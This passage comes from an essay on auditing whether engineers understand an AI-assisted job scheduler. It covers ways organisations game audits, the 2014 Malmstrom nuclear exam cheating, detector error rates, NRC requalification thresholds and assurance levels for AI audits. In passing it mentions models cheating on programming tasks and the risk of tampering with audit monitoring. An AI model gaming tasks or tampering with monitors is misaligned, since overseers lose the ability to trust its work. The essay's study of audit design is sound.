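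Suppose the scheduler company uses a small trained model to estimate how long each job will run. The auditor asks the engineers how the estimates would change if the model were retrained without the jobs that users cancelled. Cancelling a job shortens its run time, so removing these jobs should make the estimates longer, especially for customers who cancel often. The auditor then retrains the model in the test copy and compares the estimates to check the engineers' predictions. An engineer who had only watched the model's outputs would have little basis for a prediction, because she would never have seen the model trained on different data.

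Retraining a large model just for an audit would cost far too much. Its developers could instead write down predictions before a training run they already plan to do, and leave them with the auditor until the run finishes. They might predict how often the new model will cheat on programming tasks, or which of the old model's faults will disappear. This adds almost nothing to the cost of the run, which can test hundreds of predictions. But many of them would be right or wrong together, so a single run would still be fairly weak evidence, and the auditor would need to collect predictions over several runs.

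## How an organisation can pass without understanding

All the tests so far assume that an engineer's answers come from what she knows about the scheduler. A company that fails the audit may have to delay a release or explain the failure to customers, so its managers have a reason to raise the scores without improving engineers' understanding. Nobody has run enough comprehension audits to know how companies would do this, but cheating in exams and job interviews is a reasonable guide.

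| How the company could pass | How it shows | What prevents it |
|---|---|---|
| A coached spokesman answers for the team | Several engineers use the same phrases, or repeat a mistake from the company's documents | Test every engineer alone |
| Questions leak between interviews | Later engineers do better on repeated questions, but not on new ones | Give each engineer cases with different answers |
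| Engineers cram before an announced visit | Scores collapse within weeks | Keep the sample secret, and retest without notice |
| Managers pick who gets tested | Modules changed hands shortly before the audit | Use the list of responsible engineers from before the company knew about the audit |
| An AI supplies answers during a remote interview | The same person does much worse in a room without devices | Interview in person |
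| The company offers an easy system | Modules that run on the cluster are missing from the company's list | List the modules from the running code and draw at random |

It is hard to stop engineers sharing audit answers in a team of 12 people who have lunch together. Two engineers explain each critical module, so the auditor can make shared answers useless by asking each of them a different version of the question. For example, one module gives an interrupted job 30 seconds to save its work. The auditor asks the first engineer what happens when an urgent job interrupts one that needs ten seconds to save, and asks the second what happens when the interrupted job needs two minutes. The first job loses nothing and the second goes back to an old save, so an engineer who repeats her colleague's answer gets it wrong.

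Managers could give the hardest modules to their two best engineers a week before the audit, or declare a messy module "legacy" and outside the audit's scope. Some reassignments are innocent, because people resign and change teams. The auditor should ask the reason for each change and, where possible, interview both the old and the new engineer.

### Cheating among nuclear missile officers

In January 2014 the US Air Force announced that launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, who operate 150 nuclear missiles, had cheated on their monthly exams. Investigators found exam material on officers' phones while investigating illegal drugs, according to the Air Force's *Defense Department Press Briefing by Senior Air Force Officials* (2014).

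Each officer took three tests a month, with about 30 questions each and a pass mark of 90%. Some commanders decided promotions on the scores alone, so in practice 90% was not enough. In NPR's *To stop cheating, nuclear officers ditch the grades* (2014), one lieutenant said he had heard in his first year that 90% made him "a D student".

Four officers were at the centre of the cheating, which ran from November 2011 to November 2013. They texted answers to others, including a photograph of a classified answer. Investigators upheld 79 of the 88 cases they reviewed and cleared the other nine officers. Including the cases that criminal investigators kept, 100 officers came under suspicion at a base with about 200 launch officers. Some had cheated once, some had cheated many times, and others had only known about the cheating and said nothing.

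*Four 'librarians' at core of nuclear cheating ring* (Burns, 2014) explains that the answers came from the exam on emergency war orders, the messages about targeting and launching missiles. Former officers told Time that this was the hardest of the three tests and the only closed-book one. But according to *Organizational Dysfunction in the US Air Force* (Fujii-Takamoto, 2016), officers had their phones within reach in the testing areas, and staff at Malmstrom both wrote the tests and took them.

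The Air Force maintained that none of the officers had needed the answers to pass. It ordered the whole missile force to retake the exam by the end of the next day. *Missileer Retesting Nearly Complete* (Garamone, 2014) reported that, of the 472 officers who had finished by then, 21 failed. The pass rate was 95.6%, close to the 97% that the Air Force's chief of staff called the historical average in a report by Air Force Global Strike Command. However, the 34 Malmstrom officers whom the Air Force had already suspended may not have taken the retest.

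But one former officer told Time that cheating had sometimes saved him from failing, and that more people failed when headquarters sent its own tests and staff to run them. Another, Edward Warren, told NPR (2014) that as a commander he had made sure junior officers didn't fail. Probably most officers could have passed honestly and a minority could not. The pass rate looked normal for two years while officers were swapping answers, so it could not have alerted anyone.

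Outside reviewers also missed the problem. In April 2013 a Pentagon advisory group called the nuclear force "professional, disciplined, committed", according to *Cheating nuclear force described as 'thoroughly professional' in 2013* (Burns, 2014). But when investigators surveyed missile officers, 60.2% agreed to some extent that their squadron's leaders were aware of improper behaviour (Associated Press, *Nuke test cheating linked to flawed leadership*). An auditor might therefore learn more from an anonymous survey of the engineers than from an interview with their manager.

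The head of the base resigned, and the Air Force removed nine commanders. It stopped recording scores other than pass or fail, and planned to evaluate officers every 17 months with an open-book test, a closed-book test, a simulated emergency and observation on duty. It later replaced the monthly tests with an extra simulator session in which mistakes carried no penalty (Lowther, 2015, *A year later*). Lowther, who had served on the investigation team, interviewed more than 50 people at the bases a year afterwards. He found that reform was well under way but called its long-term effects uncertain.

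The promotion system gave officers who could honestly score 95% a reason to cheat. An auditor should therefore set one pass mark for each test and never rank the engineers, so that nobody gains anything by turning a passing score into a perfect one.

Reused questions made the cheating easy. According to Time's sources, senior officers who suspected cheating introduced several versions of each test, but these mostly had the same questions in a different order, and the cheating continued. Someone outside the organisation has to write new questions that have different answers.

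Many officers also saw sharing answers as looking after a colleague. They worked in crews but took the exams alone, and Fujii-Takamoto reports that their superiors had never clearly explained which kinds of help counted as cheating. The scheduler's engineers also solve problems together every day, so the auditor should tell them before the first test what they may discuss.

### Live AI help in interviews

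The missile officers needed a colleague who had already seen the questions, but an engineer in a video interview can now use AI to answer a question nobody has asked before. Some tools show AI-generated answers on the candidate's screen but stay invisible during screen sharing, according to SHRM's *When Candidates Can Fake Skills in Real Time*.

Most of the evidence comes from hiring. Fabric, a company that runs AI interviews, analysed nearly 20,000 interviews between July 2025 and January 2026 and found signs of cheating in 38.5% of candidates, and in 48% of those for technical jobs, according to SHRM. Tech Times UK's *'It's Like an Autocue'* (2026) reports that 92% of employers surveyed by the Institute of Student Employers had suspected or confirmed misconduct in recruitment, including unauthorised AI use.

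These figures are evidence that employers are worried, but they count signs and suspicions. Neither comes from an experiment in which researchers knew who had used AI, so we can't tell from them how often a detector is right. There is also little research on detecting AI use in exams. *Detecting AI-Assisted Cheating in Online Exams through Behavior Analytics* (2025) notes that very few studies have tried to spot it from how students behave during a test.

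A recruiter quoted by Tech Times UK listens for delays, filler phrases and unnatural language, but a nervous engineer working in her second language may show all three. In a study reported by Cawley (2026) in *'No recruiting team can talk to thousands of people'*, 90% of recruiters admitted turning away real candidates they had mistaken for AI.

Even a good detector would do badly in a small team. Suppose it catches 90% of people who secretly use AI and wrongly flags 10% of those who don't. If one of the 12 engineers is cheating, checking all of them would produce an average of 0.9 correct flags and 1.1 false ones, so more than half of the flags would be false.

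Follow-up questions help, though perhaps less than they used to. A co-founder of Testlify, which sells hiring tests, told SHRM that people who cheat do well at first and then struggle to explain their answers. But AI can explain answers too. *Yesterday's Interviews for Today's Engineers* (2026) concludes that remote interviews can still provide useful information, but that a correct answer may no longer establish whose reasoning produced it. It also warns that covert surveillance would create problems of fairness and validity.

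For the scheduler, the main danger is a tool that can read the code. An ordinary chatbot has no access to the 400 modules, so it would tend to give vague answers that fit any scheduler. The company's own coding agent could hear the question, search the code and give a specific, correct answer in seconds.

Because there are only 12 engineers, the auditor can interview them all in person, which avoids the problem. Phones, watches and earpieces stay outside the room. For open-book questions, the engineer uses the auditor's laptop, which holds the code and documents but has no network connection. Many employers have made a similar choice. *Is That Applicant Real?* (Employment Practices Solutions, 2026) reports that more than half of those surveyed by the hiring software company Greenhouse had added an extra human interview, although it slows down hiring.

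If the auditor can't interview every distant engineer in person, they can interview them remotely and then re-interview a random few in person with new questions. If those few score much lower in person, the auditor should not rely on the other remote interviews either. Banning AI is not enough without such checks. Many participants in Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies ignored a ban on AI, and they had far less to gain than an engineer under audit.

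### Telling cramming from learning

The auditor has to agree the standard with the company in advance, so the engineers will know an audit is coming, and some will study for it. If an engineer spends two weeks reading her modules and still understands them months later, the audit has had its intended effect. If she has forgotten them a month later, the company has a good score but is no better prepared for the next outage.

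On the day of the test, both engineers give the same answers. The auditor can tell them apart by retesting them four to eight weeks later. The company knows this window but not the exact day, because the engineers could otherwise cram again. The missile force's retest could not have shown such a difference, because it came too soon after the announcement to test how long the officers would remember anything.

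Prediction tests suit the retest because they take little effort to run and mark. The auditor writes a large pool of cases at the start and splits it at random, so that the two halves are about equally hard. Agents may have changed the modules in the meantime, so the auditor drops any case that now has a different result.

Suppose the 12 engineers predicted 80% of their 240 cases correctly in the first test, and people who had never seen the scheduler predicted 40%. In the retest, each engineer gets ten new cases on the same modules, 120 in all. Even if nobody has forgotten anything, chance could easily move the team's score by up to nine percentage points, so a fall to 75% would be weak evidence of forgetting. A fall to 50% would mean the engineers had lost most of their advantage over the outsiders.

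The first test may have taught the engineers something, particularly if they looked up what they got wrong. This is welcome, but it applies only to the modules they were asked about, so the auditor should add five cases per engineer on modules that were not in the first test. If the team does well on the old modules and badly on the others, the engineers have learned what the first test covered but do not understand the scheduler as a whole.

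A low score in the retest does not prove that anyone cheated, because honest people also forget. The consequence for the company is much the same, since nobody will be able to explain a forgotten module when it fails. The remedy for forgetting is to work on the module more often.

### What the countermeasures cost

Fifteen prediction cases take about 45 minutes, so the retest takes nine hours of the team's time on top of the interviews. Unannounced tests also interrupt work, and the auditor should not pull anyone away from a live outage. Writing a second version of the questions for the 20 sampled critical modules might take the auditor another 20 hours.

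Fear is a less visible problem. The general in charge of the missile force said that fear of failure had kept its members from identifying their weaknesses and working on them. Engineers who expect to lose their jobs over a bad answer will hide the gaps in their understanding that the company most needs to find. Garamone reported in *ICBM retesting continues, Hagel open to incentives for missileers* that the Air Force planned to retrain the officers who failed its retest and return them to duty, which was a more sensible approach.

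Suspicion can also harm innocent people. The nine officers whom investigators cleared still had to retrain and recertify before they could return to work. An auditor who suspects that an engineer had hidden help should offer her another interview, in person and with new questions, before accusing her. Her new answers will usually settle the matter.

An auditor has no power to search engineers' private messages and should accept that some cheating will go unnoticed. Criminal investigators uncovered the missile case by reading such messages, but even the Air Force did not search phones at its other two missile bases without evidence against someone there. It asked every crew member instead, and none reported any cheating, although former officers told NPR that it had gone on at one of those bases. Interview recordings are also sensitive, so the auditor should store them under code numbers,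 keep them from the company and delete them once the time for disputes has passed.

All these drawbacks are smaller if the auditor reports on the organisation rather than on named people. The interviews cover too few of each engineer's modules to judge her fairly, and she has less reason to cheat if only the auditor sees her score.

Her managers still want the company to pass. At Malmstrom, leaders pressed their units for high average scores to show that the units were ready for inspection. The audit contract should therefore forbid the company from using the results in decisions about pay, promotion or dismissal.

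Complete anonymity is impossible in a team this small. If the auditor reports that nobody understands the module that cleans up old files, everyone will know which two engineers were responsible for it. The company needs to know about that module so it can train someone, but it doesn't need to see either engineer's answers.

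## Turning test results into an audit finding

After the tests, the auditor has scores for 62 explanations of 42 scheduler modules, 24 explanations of recent changes, 240 predictions and an unannounced retest. The company's managers want one statement about whether the engineers understand the scheduler. To defend that statement if someone challenges it, the auditor has to know how often the tests give the wrong result.

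### Missed gaps and false alarms

A test misses a gap when an engineer passes it for a module she doesn't understand, and raises a false alarm when she fails it for a module she does understand. The auditor can estimate the share of gaps a test catches by giving it to outsiders, as with the sampled deep reviews. The auditor can also estimate the false alarm rate by testing engineers on modules they wrote by hand and still maintain, since few of them should fail.

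Suppose the engineers do not understand 10% of the modules. A test catches 70% of these gaps but also fails 10% of the modules the engineers do understand. Out of 1,000 modules, 70 of the 100 with gaps would fail, along with 90 of the other 900. Only 70 of the 160 failures, or 44%, would be real gaps, so an auditor who reported every failure as a gap would be wrong more often than right.

The auditor then gives the 160 failed modules a second test that has the same error rates but errs independently of the first. Of the 70 modules with real gaps, 49 (70%) fail again, and so do nine of the 90 false alarms (10%). This means 49 of the 58 modules that failed both tests, or 84%, have real gaps.

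There is a quicker way to get these figures:

odds of a gap after a failure = odds before × (share of gaps caught / false-alarm rate)

If there is a 10% chance that the engineers do not understand a module, the odds are 1 to 9. They fail a test with probability 0.7 if they do not understand the module and 0.1 if they do, so each independent failure multiplies the odds by 7. The odds become 7 to 9 (44%) after one failure and 49 to 9 (84%) after two. These results depend heavily on the starting share, since a single failure reflects a real lack of understanding 75% of the time if the engineers do not understand 30% of the modules, but 27% of the time if they do not understand 5%.

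The auditor doesn't know the starting share, p, but can estimate it from f, the share of randomly drawn modules that fail the first test:

p = (f − 0.1) / (0.7 − 0.1)

If five of the 20 sampled critical modules fail, f and p are both 25% because the false alarms and missed gaps happen to cancel out.

Requiring two failures has a price, because a real gap can slip past either test:

| Rule for recording a gap | Real gaps recorded, out of 100 | Sound modules recorded, out of 900 | Share of records that are real |
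|---|---|---|---|
| Fails one test | 70 | 90 | 44% |
| Fails either of two tests | 91 | 171 | 35% |
| Fails both tests | 49 | 9 | 84% |

The number of failures an auditor should require depends on the action that would follow. One failure is enough reason to ask an engineer to reread a module, which takes her a day. The auditor should have two failures before the company switches a module off.

### Tests that share a weakness

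The 84% figure holds only if the second test makes mistakes for different reasons than the first. Suppose the auditor misread the code and wrote a wrong answer key, which caused half of the 90 false alarms. If the auditor marks the second test against the same key, those 45 sound modules fail again. The second test then adds almost nothing, because about 47 sound modules fail both tests along with the 49 real gaps, and only 51% of double failures are real.

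Weaknesses shared by both tests also hide gaps. The first test missed 30 of the 100 gaps, and an independent second test would miss nine of those. But if 20 of the 30 are about what happens when storage fails, and neither test covers that, both tests will miss at least 20.

An interview followed by a prediction test is a fairly good pair. The auditor marks the interview against their own reading of the code and the predictions against a run of the scheduler, so misreading the code can't distort both results. Holding the tests on different days helps in case the engineer is ill or nervous on one of them. But the same engineer takes both tests and may be bad at answering timed questions, so 84% is best treated as an upper limit.

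Leaked questions are a shared weakness too, since they can raise every score at once. The US nuclear regulator's *Technical Basis for Licensed Operator Requalification Significance Determination Process* (2025) cites a case in which several lapses in exam security affected most or all of a power plant's operators. Inspectors had no evidence that anyone would otherwise have failed, but still rated the problem above Green, the regulator's least serious grade. In another case, a plant had reused too many questions. The inspectors and the plant found that scores on the parts with reused questions were similar to scores on exams without them, and concluded that the reuse had made no difference. An auditor who suspects a leak can make the same comparison.

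### When the tests disagree

If two tests measure the same ability, a failure followed by a pass is mostly noise. At the error rates above, an engineer with one failure and one pass has a 21% chance of having a gap in understanding. If the tests measure different abilities, both results may be right, because an engineer can be good at one and bad at the other.

An engineer who predicts well but explains badly may know what the scheduler usually does without understanding the mechanism, like some of the good predictors in the experiment by Baer and colleagues, or she may just be bad at putting things into words. The auditor can ask her to trace a job by pointing at the code, and give her new cases in which a component has changed, so that knowing the scheduler's usual behavior no longer helps. If she does well on both, the auditor should pass her on understanding the mechanism. Otherwise the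 auditor records a gap in her understanding of the mechanism, and notes that she would probably still notice if the scheduler behaved oddly.

An engineer who explains a module well but predicts its behavior badly worries me more than one who does the reverse. She may have learned the agent's description of the module, and the auditor can check whether her wrong predictions match mistakes in that description. The test cases may also have been too long to work through, so the auditor should give her a few shorter ones before deciding.

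An engineer who does well in interviews but explains last week's changes poorly seems to understand an older version of the module. That is more a reason to shorten the expiry date than to lower the score.

Averaging would hide all of this. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses a stricter rule, giving the whole AI system the worst rating that any stage of its life receives. The lowest of the four ratings is for inadequate access, so a company can't escape a bad rating by withholding information. But the rule magnifies false alarms. If one failed test were enough to record a gap, a team that understood all 20 sampled critical modules would still have at least one gap recorded 88% of the time. Requiring a second, independent failure lowers this to 18%.

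### How the NRC judges a group of reactor operators

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has turned individual test results into findings about organisations for decades. To renew their licences, reactor operators must keep requalifying by passing a written exam in each training programme, which lasts up to 24 months, and an operating test every year (eCFR).

NRC inspectors follow the procedure *Licensed Operator Requalification Program and Licensed Operator Performance* (2024). In the operating test, each operator performs at least five tasks and takes part in at least two simulated emergencies or other events with a crew. The plant writes and marks the tests, while the inspectors review the questions and watch some of the sessions. The inspectors then calculate the percentage of individuals who failed any part and the percentage of crews that failed in the simulator.

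| Failure rate, for individuals or for crews | What follows |
|---|---|
| Over 20% | Inspectors record a deficiency in the operators' knowledge and abilities, usually not a violation of the rules |
| Over 40% | A "White" finding, one grade above Green, which brings an extra inspection |
| 50% or more | The NRC may inspect the plant's whole training programme |

The 40% threshold comes from the NRC's *Licensed Operator Requalification Significance Determination Process* (2019). The NRC acknowledges that both lower thresholds rest on expert judgement. It chose 20% to screen out isolated problems and doubled it to get 40%, and it says experience has supported both choices.

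Several parts of this carry over to the scheduler. Either rate can trigger action, so strong individuals can't make up for a crew that works badly together. An operator who fails needs remedial training and a new exam, but only a cluster of failures becomes a finding about the plant. Among 12 engineers, "over 20%" means three or more. If all 12 understand the scheduler and each has a 3% chance of failing the prediction test, the chance of three or more failures is below 1%, so the threshold is reasonable even for a small team.

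The NRC also checks the quality of the exam. For example, a question counts as flawed if an operator can answer it just by looking it up. If more than 20% of the written questions are flawed, inspectors review a second version of the exam, and if more than 40% are flawed, that is itself a White finding. A repeat exam can't reuse a question unchanged, and a repeated task must differ enough to require different actions.

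If the NRC loses confidence in a plant's exams, it can run its own. The scheduler company and its auditor could divide the work similarly between audits, with the company testing its own engineers and the auditor checking the questions and the marking. The NRC's arrangements may change, since it proposed a broad overhaul of its licensing and oversight rules in September (gHale, 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*).

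### How much assurance the audit can give

Readers of a finding also need to know how thoroughly the auditor investigated. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this, which grade the auditor's confidence in a conclusion rather than the company. An audit can therefore establish with high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor.

| Level | Typical audit | What it can still miss |
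|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks on one system, relying heavily on the company's own statements | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months, with internal documents, staff interviews and some continuous monitoring | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, with full access to the models and authority to examine anything | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
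| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks by several teams, including unannounced inspections | Completely new ways of evading the checks |

The proposal recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It very roughly estimates the cost at $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1 and $1 million or more for AAL-2. In January 2026, it described AAL-3 as very difficult and AAL-4 as infeasible.

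A comprehension audit could reach AAL-2, which Bodkin and colleagues also consider to give enough access and time. AAL-1 is too short, since the deep reviews of the scheduler alone take four auditors more than four weeks. The typical access at AAL-2 includes staff interviews and internal records, but the contract should also name the things that a comprehension audit can't do without:

- the code and settings that are actually running, and the record of who approved each change
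- an isolated copy of the system in which the auditor can break things
- the list of responsible engineers from before the company knew about the audit
- the right to choose whom to interview, in person and at short notice

AAL-3 would require years of contact with the team, frequent unannounced tests and payment from someone other than the company. AAL-4 seems unattainable for this kind of audit because the auditor can't rule out well-hidden cheating.

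A correct finding can still mislead. *Frontier AI Auditing* gives the example of an audit that finds a company's flagship product well controlled but leaves a riskier system elsewhere unexamined. That finding misleads people who take it as a verdict on the whole company. The paper also warns that safe components can combine into an unsafe system, and that a small change in settings can invalidate a conclusion.

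All of these apply to the scheduler. Its engineers may understand every module without knowing how five of them interact. More importantly, the scheduler relies on a storage system that another team maintains. If nobody on that team knows when storage slows down, customers can lose a week of training however well the scheduler's engineers do on their tests. A customer who read only "the engineers understand the scheduler" would feel safer than they should.

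### A model finding

Before the tests, the auditor and the company agree on what will count as meeting the standard. A module has a confirmed gap if it fails two separate tests. No critical module in the sample may have a confirmed gap, and no more than 20% of the ordinary modules in the sample may have one, a figure borrowed from the NRC.

In the invented case, five of the 20 sampled critical modules fail the interviews, and three of those also fail a prediction test on another day. Of the 18 ordinary modules, three fail once and one fails twice. The auditor writes:

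| Part of the finding | Text |
|---|---|
| Conclusion | The company did not meet the agreed standard for critical modules. It met the standard for ordinary modules. The sample of low-stakes modules was too small for a conclusion. |
| Scope | The job scheduler, with 400 modules and 12 responsible engineers. The auditor drew 20 critical, 18 ordinary and four low-stakes modules at random, and tested the team on five paths across modules. The finding does not cover the storage system or anything else the company runs. |
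| Date | The version running on August 3, 2026. |
| Gaps | Critical: the modules that interrupt jobs, clean up old files and restart the scheduler after a crash. Ordinary: the module that reports usage to customers. The team also could not work out what happens when storage fills up during an interruption. |
| Confidence | Moderate (AAL-2). Each critical gap is about 94% likely to be real if the estimated error rates are right and the two tests were independent. About ten of the 40 critical modules probably have gaps, but the sample would fit anything from three to about 25. |
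| Other evidence | The engineers predicted 80% of cases correctly, against 40% for outsiders, and 75% in an unannounced retest seven weeks later. |
| Expiry | February 3, 2027, or earlier for any module whose engineer leaves or whose code changes substantially. |

The estimate of ten critical gaps is easy to overlook. The auditor found only three because the audit covered half of the critical modules and used a rule that catches about half of the gaps. A company that fixed those three and announced that it met the standard would probably still have about seven to find.

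The finding gives no overall percentage. A statement like "The engineers understand 85% of the scheduler" would combine test results for a module that formats dates and one that can destroy a week of training, and readers couldn't tell what the other 15% was.

The company should see a draft, correct factual errors and have its remaining objections recorded in the final report. It should also be able to appeal. Bodkin and colleagues want an independent board to rely mainly on the record of the original interview, because people could study before a new one. I share that concern, but a board that rereads the same questions and answers can repeat the auditor's mistake. I would add a few new prediction cases at a day's notice, which leaves little time to study.

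If the company refuses access or keeps postponing interviews, the auditor should still report a result for the module. Bodkin and colleagues propose "Unable to Assess", which carries the same restrictions as a failure until the interview takes place.

### Retraining, simplifying or withdrawing

Retraining is the cheapest remedy, and it suits a module that is understandable but that nobody has studied. The engineer studies the module, deliberately breaks it in the test copy and explains it to a colleague. A month later, the auditor could check whether the retraining worked by asking the engineer to make a small change to the module and explain what else the change affects. This check adapts the delayed change request from *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026), which tests whether understanding outlasts the original work with the AI.

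Simplifying a module is better if two capable engineers have studied it and still can't predict its behavior. The company can split it up, remove features nobody asked for, or replace clever code with something slower and plainer. Because nobody understands the code being changed, the engineers should first run the old and new versions side by side on recorded jobs. An agent can write the simpler version, but someone still has to understand it.

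Withdrawal makes sense if a failure could do serious harm before anyone learns the module. The company could switch off the module that cleans up old files and buy more disks for a month. It can't switch off the module that interrupts jobs, because urgent work would have to wait. It could go back to the last version of that module that somebody understood, if the old code can still read the current records. Or it could have a person approve every interruption of a job on more than 100 machines.

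Bodkin and colleagues would halt releases that depend on failed work. If a unit failed repeatedly, they would also take away its right to release and make it roll back affected releases. They would give a less serious gap a conditional pass, with a deadline and a named manager responsible for fixing it.

The auditor also has to ask why the gaps arose. If agents rewrite code faster than anyone can read it, retraining engineers on three modules won't prevent gaps in other modules. In that case the company needs to limit how many changes each engineer approves, or hire more engineers.

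### How soon a finding goes stale

Reactor operators can go a year between operating tests partly because a reactor changes slowly. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, and recommends that findings list the conditions they depend on and expire when those conditions no longer hold.

The scheduler's code and team both change. If agents substantially rewrite 5% of the modules each week, chosen at random, about 40% will have changed after ten weeks. If each of the 12 engineers has a 15% chance of leaving in a given year, there is a 62% chance that at least one will leave within six months.

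The auditor should therefore let the finding expire separately for each module. When agents rewrite a critical module, its result is no longer valid until both engineers have passed a few new prediction cases, which takes about an hour. When an engineer leaves, the successor gets a deadline, for which Bodkin and colleagues suggest two months in important systems. A serious outage should also trigger new tests, especially if the scheduler's behavior surprised the engineers who responded. Everything else can wait for the next full audit, which should happen at least every six months in a fast-changing system.

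### Whether to publish the scores

Customers trust the scheduler with weeks of work and can't examine the engineers. Publishing audit findings would let customers compare suppliers and make it harder for managers to hide a bad result. Bodkin and colleagues favour publishing redacted reports and regular summaries of trends, with randomly chosen audits kept separate from those chosen because auditors expected trouble. Without that separation, a company whose auditors concentrated on its weakest areas would seem worse than its competitors.

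The strongest argument against publishing scores is that companies will start working for the score, as the missile units at Malmstrom did. They might also shop around for lenient auditors. Scores from different companies aren't comparable, since each audit has its own standard, questions and outsiders. Publishing a list of modules that nobody understands would also help attackers.

*Frontier AI Auditing* suggests giving the full report to the board, senior executives and, in some cases, regulators, while the public gets a standard summary of the scope, assurance level and conclusions. The auditor would attest that the summary is fair. I think that is about right, but the summary should also include how many critical modules are estimated to have gaps and how many confirmed gaps remain open, because "did not meet the standard" could mean one module or 25. The test scores and module names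 can stay private.
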